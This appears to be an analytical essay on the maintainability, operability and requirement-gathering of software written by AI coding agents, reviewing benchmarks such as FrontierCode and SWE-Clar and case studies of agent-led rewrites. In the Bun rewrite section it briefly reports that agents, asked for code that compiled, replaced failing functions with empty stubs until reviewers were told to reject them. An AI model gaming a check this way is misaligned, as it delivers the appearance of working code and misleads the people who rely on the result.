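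Some of the agents also did little restructuring. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its final code in a single edit, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually, modifying files an average of 18.3 times per run.

It is tempting to read all this as evidence of poor maintainability, but shorter code usually leaves less to read and less to break. If an agent really can produce the same behaviour with 38% of the lines, it may have made later changes cheaper. The question is how much of the saving comes from leaving things out. A program at the 75% mark may fail a quarter of the tests, and the tests themselves run only about four-fifths of the original code on average. If code length were proportional to tested features, an agent that omitted as much as it could would still need about

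0.75 × 0.80 = 60%

of the original's lines, or some 1,840. The actual median is well below that. This estimate is crude, since one untested feature can take more code than ten tested ones, but it suggests that omission is only part of the explanation.

The choice of language probably also explains part of the difference in length. The originals are mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++, while the agents often chose Python, which tends to need less code. The originals are also several years old and may contain support for old systems that no test covers. Still, omissions can be hard to notice, like the eleven dead options in the agents' version of `less`.

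The number of files matters less than it seems to. Dividing the medians gives about 390 lines per file for the agents and 205 for the originals, and a developer can work comfortably in a file of 390 lines. Having few files would be a bigger problem in a program the size of FFmpeg, but the agents did not get far enough with such programs to allow a comparison. The originals in this analysis are small, with a median length about a third of that for the whole benchmark.

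None of these counts measures how hard the code is to change. Researchers could measure this by asking developers to add the same feature to an agent's version and to the original, then recording how long it took and what broke.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge each proposed change, called a pull request, and in doing so judge whether the code will be a burden later. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

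The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, and gave a main reason for each rejection. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They were told to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the highest rate a model could reasonably reach and divides the models' results by it. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

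METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the 68% itself. With 47 patches, the usual 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be from 55% to 81%. A model with a raw score of 34% would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. The gap remains at both ends of that range, but its exact size is too uncertain to rely on much.

The maintainers could reject a patch for its quality, which included wordy code and ignoring the project's standards, but also for reasons unrelated to maintainability, such as not fixing the problem or breaking other code. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests, and more passed them and were rejected only for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

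The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The changes were also small, with human patches averaging about 17 lines. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

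Data from live projects suggest something similar. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis of 456,000 pull requests by agents in 61,000 repositories. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, compared with headline scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. These rates don't measure code quality alone, because maintainers turn down pull requests for many reasons, such as never having wanted the feature.

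### FrontierCode

Asking maintainers to review every patch is slow, and each new model needs a new round of reviews. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to record the maintainers' judgement in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the developer listed the criteria a patch had to meet before they would merge it.

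Ordinary tests check whether the patch works, and the project's own tools check that it builds and follows the formatting rules. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, because a test that passes without the repair doesn't detect the problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model judges readability and design against the developer's written instructions. Since a good solution may use different function names from the developer's, another model can adapt the tests to fit.

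Some criteria are "blockers", which the developer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. A model's score is the average over its attempts.

One blocker shows what this method can detect that a test of the output cannot. The task was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` for a C++ project and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 handled warnings of several lines in roughly the second of these ways:

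```cpp
// What the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is out of date.\n"
              << "Use the new one instead.\n";

// What the agent wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is out of date.\n";
std::cerr     << "Use the new one instead.\n";
```

Here `std::cerr` is the program's standard channel for error messages, and `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to the same place, so both versions print the same text. If the maintainers later redirect warnings to a file, the first version will still work, but the second will put the first line in the file and the rest on the screen. Whoever makes that change would have to find every such warning in the project. In the earlier formula, the agent's version has a larger h and a larger r for a change that maintainers could well want.

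Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, kept the grading method but made the tasks larger and stricter. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

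Scores fell by different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, Grok 4.7 from 47.6% to 28.6%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in the company's comparison.

The share of a model's patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as its score, because no patch can score above 100%. For example, a model could score about 49% by clearing the blockers on 60% of its attempts and meeting 82% of the weighted criteria on those (0.60 × 0.82). A score of 49.1% therefore does not mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's patches.

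The 49.1% score reflects correctness as well as maintainability. A patch gets the same zero for a bug as for a design that the maintainer rejects, and Cognition's thoroughness criteria are mostly about correctness. On this test, which is stricter than SWE-bench's, leading models often fall short of what a careful maintainer would accept. It is not known how much of the shortfall would make later changes harder, because nobody has followed the accepted and rejected patches.

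Both METR and Cognition also used established projects, where an agent can see how earlier contributors did things. The reminder service starts with an empty folder, so the agent has no existing conventions to follow, and the owner of the electrical firm can't review the code as a maintainer would.

### A controlled trial of later changes

Borg and colleagues measured maintainability more directly. One group of developers, some using AI tools and some not, added time as a search criterion to a Java web application for finding recipes. New developers then added cost as a criterion to the resulting code, without using AI and without knowing who had written it.

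Of 449 volunteers, 151 finished their task, and 95% of these were professional developers. In the first stage, participants wrote 39 programs with AI and 37 without it. In the second stage, 40 developers extended code from the AI group and 35 extended code written without AI.

| Result of the second stage | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to add the feature | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
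| Mean CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of code were equal, so none of these differences is good evidence of an effect. The 37-minute advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was −0.079, which means that if one picked a developer at random from each group, the one with the AI-assisted code would have finished first about 54% of the time.

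The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis that adjusted for the first developers' skill in Java and experience with AI. It estimated that code from habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend, with a 95% range from 46% less to 33% more. Their code still scored slightly higher in CodeHealth, by 0.1 points.

The trial found no sign that AI help had made the code harder to change, which counts against the more pessimistic reading of the merge studies. But it could easily have missed a medium-sized effect. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 developers in the second stage and got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting an effect of that size and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Many of the times are participants' own estimates, because about half of all participants took breaks. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second stage submitted a working program. Most of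 the others may have been busy, but anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing would be missing from the results.

The comparison also reflects differences other than AI use. The researchers randomly assigned the second developers to the code but let the first developers choose whether to use AI, and the group that chose AI included more Java beginners.

The more important limitation is the age of the tools. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and the participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor to help them write code that they directed themselves. None of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so the trial compares two kinds of human-supervised code. A person who reads an assistant's suggestions before accepting them may remove the problems that a reviewer would later complain about, but nobody checked the code in ProgramBench this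 way.

In the trial, developers who extended the AI group's code made an already complex function more complex in 55% of cases, against 31% in the other group, yet they took no longer. Either the added complexity was harmless or it would have slowed developers only from the third or fourth feature on. Borg and colleagues mention a later study of 806 GitHub projects, in which He and colleagues found that adopting Cursor sped up development but also led to more complex code and more automated warnings. Complexity and warnings are only proxies for maintainability, so experiments in which agents make many changes in a row are a better way to find out whether any harm accumulates.

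### Rewriting instead of maintaining

An enthusiast for coding agents might reply that maintainability will soon stop mattering. If an agent can write a new program in an afternoon, the owner can replace the old one whenever she wants a change, however badly its code was organised. Programmers already treat machine code this way when they edit the source code and recompile it.

If code that is hard to change can easily be replaced, a maintainer's objections to its style matter much less. Reproduction benchmarks are the best evidence for this argument, because rebuilding a program from its behaviour is most of what a rewrite involves. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's near-perfect copy of gotree cost $251.

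Let C be the cost of making a change in the existing code and R the cost of a rewrite that includes the change, with the risk of regressions counted in both. A sensible owner picks the cheaper option and pays

min(C, R).

Adding text messages took 4 hours in the well-organised version of the reminder service and 11 in the version with repeated code. If a rewrite takes 8 hours, the owner of the second version will choose it, and the advantage of good organisation falls from 7 hours to 4. If a rewrite takes 3 hours, both owners will choose it and the advantage disappears. The rewrite time, R, therefore limits how much extra work bad code can cause, and the argument depends on how low R can go. R includes more than the time spent generating code.

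First, a rewrite needs a specification. The old program can supply the correct answer for everything that should stay the same, but the owner is asking for a rewrite because she wants something to be different, and somebody has to say where the difference ends. After three years, many of the firm's rules may exist only in the code. Suppose it contains this line:

```python
if customer_id == 17: continue
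```

Clear code makes a program easier to rewrite as well as to change. For example, a program that sends payment reminders might skip customer 17. An agent rewriting it can't tell from that line whether customer 17 is the largest client, whom the owner doesn't want chased, or a test account that somebody forgot to remove. If the first developer had called the rule `pays_at_sixty_days`, the agent would know to keep it.

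The owner also needs tests that record what the program does now, or she won't know what the rewrite has broken. An agent can generate them by running the old program, though they will have gaps and preserve old mistakes, as reference tests do. Someone must also decide which of the recorded results should change. Without good tests, every rewrite puts all the program's features at risk, whereas a small change in well-separated code endangers only a few.

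Finally, the new program has to take over the old one's data. Replacing `cal` is easy in this respect because it stores nothing. The reminder service has years of invoices, payments and past reminders, which the new program may organise differently. Suppose the old program stored only the number of reminders sent for each invoice, while the new one uses the date of the last reminder to decide when to send the next. If the agent fills in the missing date with the day of the switch, every late payer gets a few extra days. If it uses the date of the invoice, dozens of customers could get the firmest email on the same morning. Both choices would pass tests that start with an empty database. The owner would have to make this decision even if the new code were free.

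## Running the software in production

Software is "in production" once real users depend on it. From then on somebody has to operate it, which in a large company is a team's full-time job and at the electrical firm falls to the bookkeeper and perhaps a contractor. Operability is how cheaply and reliably these people can do seven jobs:

| Operator's job | Example for the reminder service | Would comparing printed output reveal that the program makes this job impossible? |
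|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Install and start it on the firm's server | Partly: a program that won't start fails every test, but only on the designers' machine |
| Configure | Change the email password without editing code | Only if a test changes the setting |
| Monitor | Notice that no emails have gone out since Tuesday | Only if a test causes a failure and the original reports it |
| Scale | Handle ten times as many invoices | Only with large inputs and a time limit |
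| Upgrade | Install a new version and keep three years of records | Only if a test opens data saved by an older version |
| Restore | Restart after a power cut without repeating emails | Only if a test interrupts the program |
| Pay | Keep the server bill at £10 a month instead of £200 | No |

ProgramBench covers part of the first job, because the agent's build script has to work in the benchmark's environment. A designer could add tests for most of the other jobs, but recording a program's output on ordinary inputs won't produce those tests.

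Restoring is a good example of how two programs can match until something goes wrong. Suppose the reminder service has 40 emails to send one morning. One agent writes

```python
for invoice in overdue:
    send_email(invoice)
    save_as_sent(invoice)
```

and another writes

```python
for invoice in overdue:
    send_email(invoice)
save_all_as_sent(overdue)
```

A program that saves its records after each email and one that saves them only at the end both send the same 40 emails and leave the same records. But if the power fails after 25 emails, the first will repeat at most one of them when it restarts, while the second will send all 25 again. Saving before sending would avoid the repeats, but a power cut could then leave a customer marked as reminded who never got the email. The owner has to say which mistake she minds less, unless her email provider can recognise and reject duplicates.

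### A slow copy under load

Whether it matters that a slow copy can pass ProgramBench, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, depends on how much work arrives. Let λ be the number of requests per second and s the seconds of processor time that each one takes. The share of one processor's time that the program needs is

u = λs.

If the original takes 0.05 seconds per request and four requests arrive each second, u is 0.2, and one processor is idle most of the time. A copy that is ten times slower has

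u = 4 × 0.5 = 2,

so a single processor finishes two requests each second while four arrive. After a minute 120 requests are waiting, and the next user waits another minute for an answer. A test that sends one request at a time would get the right answer in half a second.

The operator can make up for slow code by renting more processors, if the program can use them, but this adds to the monthly bill. The added cost wouldn't matter for a calendar that someone runs twice a day, but for a busy service it can be reason enough to replace working code. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) gives lower processor use per request as one reason for rewriting the service through which customers' programs reach its models, after traffic had grown about 1,800-fold in under three years.

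No benchmark measures how an agent's copy of a program performs in production. The closest evidence is case reports from a few companies that have used agents to rebuild large programs. People whose employers sell coding agents wrote most of these reports, and companies are more likely to publish rebuilds that went well.

### A compiler that nobody had to operate

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

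Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents got from them, and didn't supervise individual changes. At first, he used existing compiler test suites to check correctness, and the agents could divide the failing tests among themselves. They could no longer divide the work this way when they reached the kernel, because compiling it is a single enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

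Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a second oracle. His software compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If the kernel failed, the software recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed the fault down. Each agent could then work on a different file.

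The compiler passed 99% of most test collections, including GCC's "torture" tests. It can also build FFmpeg and the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. But the machine code it produces with all optimisations on is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini gives no timings, so it isn't clear how much slower the compiled programs run.

Efficiency can even determine whether a program works at all. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler can generate correct instructions for it, which would pass a test that checked only correctness, but they take up more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles this stage instead.

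Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added a system that ran the tests on every change and enforced the results more strictly, but repairs and additions still "frequently broke existing functionality", and he found that he had almost reached the limits of the model. An operator would therefore risk breaking existing features with every upgrade.

Carlini calls the compiler "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler" and reports no use in production, so there are no incidents to count. The experiment is good evidence that software written by the model could pass 99% of the tests without being ready for production. But it was meant to find the limits of a model that is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how far current models' software falls short of production readiness when it passes such tests.

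### Regressions after Bun's move to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. This had led to crashes and to memory leaks, in which a program keeps taking up memory without releasing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

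The agents could read the old source code, and their work was checked against Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks. The tests did more than compare output. Many looked for memory leaks, and some used up all of a machine's network connections or started around 10,000 processes. Through these tests, Sumner's team had built up an unusually good record of what operating Bun requires, which a new product would not have.

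Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasoning. Sumner read their output and, when something went wrong, usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Before merging the new version, he checked that the tests were really running. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work.

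After the merge on 14 May, Bun released the Rust version as a "canary", a preview for users willing to try unfinished software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to it on 17 June. In July, Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and confirmed that it contained the Rust version, which had not yet had a regular release.

By 8 July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions. One came from a temporary value that nobody had replaced. Bun keeps a list of long file names in blocks of 2,048, but an agent had set the block size to 64. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which was enough for the tests but not for some real projects, and Bun crashed on them.

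Another regression appeared only in the version that users run. Zig's `assert` checks a condition and always executes the code inside it. The Rust command that replaced it, `debug_assert!`, is left out of release builds altogether, and one of these commands contained a step that updates the list of changed files. Python has the same trap:

```python
assert save_as_sent(invoice)
```

Suppose a program uses a single `assert` statement both to save a record of an email it has sent and to check that the save worked. If the operator starts Python with `-O`, which removes `assert` statements, the program never saves the record, and the customer gets the same email again the next morning. Tests catch this only if they run the program the way the operator will.

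Sumner also reports improvements that no comparison of output could detect. In one trial, Bun packaged the same 60-module project 2,000 times without restarting:

| Measure | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after 2,000 builds | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |
| Program size on Linux | 88 MB | 70 MB |
| Web requests per second, Bun's own server | 169,600 | 177,700 |
| Typical start-up time of Claude Code on Linux | 517 ms | 464 ms |

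The Zig version leaked about 3 MB per build. A server that packages code for every visitor would eventually run out of memory, even if all its output was correct. The translation doesn't account for all of the difference, because the team also worked separately on leaks and program size afterwards.

Prisma, a database company, had trouble with Bun's connections not recovering after a virtual machine was paused and resumed. One of Prisma's engineers said the Rust version handled this "perfectly". Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the switch in Claude Code. Both reports are encouraging, but Sumner doesn't give crash rates for the two versions in production. Those would be the most useful figures, since crashes were a main reason for the rewrite.

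### Replacing a system while people use it

Sumner replaced everything at once because a gradual move would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. GitHub gradually replaced its Copilot runtime, the software that manages sessions, tools and calls to language models for its coding agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the company moved the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led most of the work with a team's support. He estimated that it took around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The summary line of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

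The team replaced one component per pull request and put out 135 releases along the way, so users never all switched from the old program to the new one on a single day. If a release has a problem, the operators have only a few recent changes to examine, and they can return to the previous release without giving up the whole project. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, an average of about 6,250 lines of new code each, which is still a lot to review. Teammates did review the work, but Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

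The old runtime was the natural reference for correct behaviour, though Engineer's Codex warns that an old system's hidden behaviour "is exactly what agents miss". InfoQ lists automated tests and human review among the checks.

In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast when it ran as a separate process and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside the application that used it. Running it inside the application was still optional in October. The 135 releases are evidence that GitHub could keep delivering software during the move, but Engineer's Codex's summary has no count of regressions, withdrawn releases or outages.

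Anthropic's rewrite of its own service from Python to Rust shows why checking code can take longer than writing it. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week, but customers' programs relied on quirks that no test covered, and nobody could fully define correct behaviour. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

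The owner of the electrical firm could do something similar if an agent rewrote her reminder service. For a month, both programs would prepare each morning's emails, but only the old one would send them, and the bookkeeper would check any differences. This would reveal cases that no test designer had thought of, such as a builder who pays five invoices with one cheque. It would not show whether the new program survives a power cut unless one happened that month. This comparison would also be impossible for the firm's first reminder service, because there would be no old program to run beside it.

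That limits what we can learn from these rebuilds about new products. Bun's team already knew which workloads exhaust memory, and GitHub already had users, release procedures and people who knew how the old runtime failed. The agents got much of this knowledge from the tests and the old code, whereas an agent that starts with the owner's paragraph has to think of the power cut on its own.

### Benchmarks for operators

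Some benchmarks test parts of an operator's work. Yang and colleagues mention several in which an agent has to get an existing project running, such as EnvBench, and others in which it has to make existing code faster, such as SWE-Perf. In the speed benchmarks, the correct behaviour is already known and must stay the same. The setup benchmarks cover only the beginning of deployment, and the agent doesn't have to keep the program running for a month or upgrade it once it holds users' data.

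SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the profession of keeping online services running. Claude Fable 5.1 completed fewer than a quarter of the benchmark's tasks with help from substitute models.

Even a perfect score at repairing running systems wouldn't show that an agent can build one that is easy to repair. An operator works with whatever the builder left behind: log files, settings, backups and instructions. Suppose the firm's email password expires on a Tuesday and the reminders stop. If the agent that built the service wrote

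```python
try:
    send_email(invoice)
except MailError as error:
    log.error("Invoice %s not sent: %s", invoice, error)
    alert_office()
```

the bookkeeper gets a message that morning, and the log contains the reason. If it wrote

```python
try:
    send_email(invoice)
except MailError:
    pass
```

the program ignores the failure and carries on, and the owner may find out weeks later when she wonders why nobody is paying. A brilliant diagnostician could still work out what happened, but would have to start without any record of the error. The skills can also come apart the other way. An agent might add thorough logs and alerts out of habit, because much of the code it learned from has them, and then misread those logs during a real failure.

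To measure the builder's skill, a benchmark would have to keep the operator the same and vary the software, for instance by causing the same faults in services that different agents had built. It should do this on the hosting system that customers will use, since Vinext's worst security flaw arose from how it stored requests on Cloudflare's servers. When the password expired, both versions of the reminder service would stop sending emails at the same moment, but the firm would take longer to notice and fix the problem with one version than with the other.

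## Unclear requirements and how benchmarks simulate them

The owner's paragraph about the reminder service doesn't specify whether, after a power cut, she would rather it send an email twice or not at all. An agent needs to know this to decide how the service should restart. The paragraph leaves out many other decisions too, so the agent has to start by finding out what she wants. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this skill with a simulated client, but they cover only some of the ways a request can be unclear.

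### Five kinds of unclear requirement

| Kind | Example from the reminder service | Would a question to the owner settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted: she knows it but left it out | Builders get 30 days to pay and householders get 14 | Yes, if the agent thinks to ask |
| Ambiguous: her words have two readings | Reminders stop once customers "have paid", which could mean one invoice or everything they owe | Yes, if the agent notices both readings |
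| Conflicting: two people want different things | The owner wants the firm email after two weeks, but the bookkeeper, who takes the angry phone calls, wants to wait six | Only if the agent learns of the conflict and she has the authority to decide |
| Undiscovered: she learns of it by seeing the product | She reads the firmest email with her name under it and decides that she would rather phone | No, because she would have approved the email beforehand |
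| Future: the need does not exist yet | In two years the firm wins a council contract, and the council accepts reminders only through its website | No, because nobody knows |

Which of these kinds a requirement belongs to depends partly on how the agent asks about it. "Is there anything else?" probably wouldn't remind the owner of her largest client, but "Is there anyone you never want to chase?" might. Showing her a list of the customers who would get an email tomorrow would almost certainly remind her.

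Software engineers have long used more than questions to work out requirements. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists interviews, observation, workshops and prototypes as ways to uncover tacit, ambiguous or conflicting needs. Someone watching the bookkeeper for an afternoon might notice that she enters cheques only on Fridays, a habit she wouldn't think to mention. In a workshop, she and the owner could argue about the firm email before any customer received it. The survey also covers agents that combine several people's expectations, but the evaluations of these agents don't establish whether those people would agree with the result.

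Prototypes help with needs that people recognise but can't describe. *User-Guided Evolution* (2026) argues that when versions of a program are easy to generate, letting users try them can be a way of finding requirements. This could be an advantage of coding agents. A human developer might work for a day on a version that the owner quickly rejects, while an agent could show her several in a morning. Before delivery, a developer can prepare for future needs only by keeping the program easy to change.

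### Questioning a program and questioning a product manager

Yang and colleagues compare running a reference program to questioning a product manager. They are right that the agent has to decide what to ask and in what order. They add that the agent doesn't have to probe blindly, because the documentation lists the program's options, much as a new employee starts with whatever notes exist.

But the comparison works only for omitted and ambiguous requirements. If the documentation for `cal` doesn't mention September 1752, the agent can run the program for that month and see the missing days. If a sentence in the documentation has two readings, one run usually shows which is right. The other three kinds of unclear requirements don't arise. The maintainers may have disagreed about whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday, but the program already reflects their decision. Nobody will look at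 the finished copy and realize they want something else, and no new need can appear while the agent works.

The program is also a more dependable source than any manager. It gives the same answer every time and produces some result for every input, even inputs nobody considered, though the result for those may be an accident of the code. An agent can also query it hundreds of times, whereas a manager would soon tire of so many questions.

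The manager is a better source than the program in one respect, because she can state the rules directly. A run of the program shows the output for one input, and the agent has to guess the rule behind it. The owner of the electrical firm can tell the agent never to remind anyone who has agreed to pay in instalments. She can also explain why, which helps the agent with cases that neither of them has raised. An agent that is good at working out requirements by running a program has practised inferring rules from examples, which is a different skill from getting a busy person to explain what she means.

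### SWE-Clar

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, has 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers and where several of the researchers work. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The researchers started with 122 candidates that had at least eight milestones and 20 messages, and chose jobs that they could run locally and check with tests. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from each client's request and conversation with the freelancer. Two people with industry experience then checked the tasks for consistency.

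The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files, sometimes including a partly working program. It then questions a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. The client is told to answer each question fully but not to volunteer unrelated details. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part it wants to discuss. Another copy of Luna, the supervisor, checks each reply before the agent sees it. The supervisor asked for changes to 561 of 4,418 replies. Of those 561, 46.0% went from wrong to right and 2.9% went from right to wrong, so the review corrected about 6% of all replies.

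The agent can ask as many questions as it likes. When it stops, two separate runs start from that conversation. In one, the agent builds the software without further help, and the task counts as passed only if every acceptance test passes. In the other, it answers roughly five questions per task about the requirements, and a judge model scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The runs have to be separate because the questions contain hints, such as when a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund reveals that some don't.

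GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, 67% (95% confidence interval 58% to 76%). Claude Opus 5 passed 63%, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%, and GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%. On the questions about requirements, scores ranged from 71.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 87.5% for Astra. Astra cost an average of $5.39 per task, but comparing this with the $4,000 or more that clients paid would be unfair, because the benchmark leaves out the clients' own accounts and data, deployment, and everything after delivery.

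To find out how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues ran two of the models with no questions, with questions as usual, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 51.5% |

The last column divides the improvement from asking by the improvement from knowing everything:

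(after questions − no questions) / (complete − no questions).

For Luna this is

(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43/69 ≈ 62.3%,

and for GLM-5.3 Flash it is

(39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34/66 ≈ 51.5%.

The same figures roughly divide the failures by cause. Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions and 25 with the complete requirements, so about half of its failures came from not knowing a requirement and the rest from failing to implement what it knew. The split is similar for GLM-5.3 Flash, at 32 and 29. These were the two cheapest models in the comparison. It isn't known how Astra's 33 failures divide.

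The gap remains partly because agents stop asking questions too soon. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, even though agents could ask as many questions as they wanted. Agents could work out some of the rest from the files. Agents on ProgramBench also tended to submit their work long before they had to, and in both cases they couldn't see how much they were missing.

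Knowing a requirement doesn't guarantee that the agent will build it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if a customer's history was malformed and return nothing if the history was valid but empty. Its code began by converting the history to a list, roughly like this:

```python
history = list(history)
```

In Python, this turns an invalid empty dictionary, `{}`, into a valid empty list, `[]`, so the error never appeared. For each model, between 6.1% and 7.8% of all requirements had a correct answer but failing code. Agents also sometimes left a detail out of their answer but got it right in the program.

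Li and colleagues also tried letting the agents ask questions while they were coding. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that new answers got mixed up with older assumptions already built into the code. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the usual advice to show clients work in progress. The main benefit of doing that is the client's feedback, but the simulated client never looked at the unfinished software and had nothing to discover in it. Stronger models might also handle the interruptions better.

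### ICAE-Bench

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) has 480 tasks based on finished open-source programs, 40 in each of 12 programming languages. For each project, a model wrote a complete requirements document and turned the project's tests into pairs of inputs and expected outputs. Further tests cover unusual cases, and the original program had to pass all of them.

The researchers then made three vague versions of each document, from L1, the vaguest, to L3. For L1, a model rewrites the document as if it came from a non-technical manager who describes business problems and leaves out the details. These requests average 276 tokens, compared with 6,764 for the full documents. L2 restores some of the missing details. L3 keeps most of the document but hides at most three details that nobody could guess, such as an obscure constant, and replaces one or two others with vague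 references.

The agent can ask up to 16 questions of a simulated client, played by DeepSeek-V3.2. Each hidden detail has a written answer and a list of phrases that should prompt it. If a question matches, the client gives the answer, for up to three details at a time. Otherwise, it gives a standard refusal. The client is instructed to reveal information reluctantly, "like squeezing toothpaste".

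At the vaguest level, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of all test cases, GPT-5.5 37.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.0%, GLM-5.1 26.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21.8% and MiniMax-M2.5 0.8%. Depending on the model, between 1 and 13 of the 480 programs passed every test. These results aren't comparable with Astra's 67% on SWE-Clar, because the models are older and the original projects average about 35,500 lines of code.

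Several experiments on a subset of 50 smaller projects suggest that asking was only part of the difficulty:

- GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The extra questions uncovered more hidden details, but more of them also met with a refusal.
- The researchers gave the agents every available answer in advance, attached to the vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original document, perhaps because they had to piece the requirements together from fragments.
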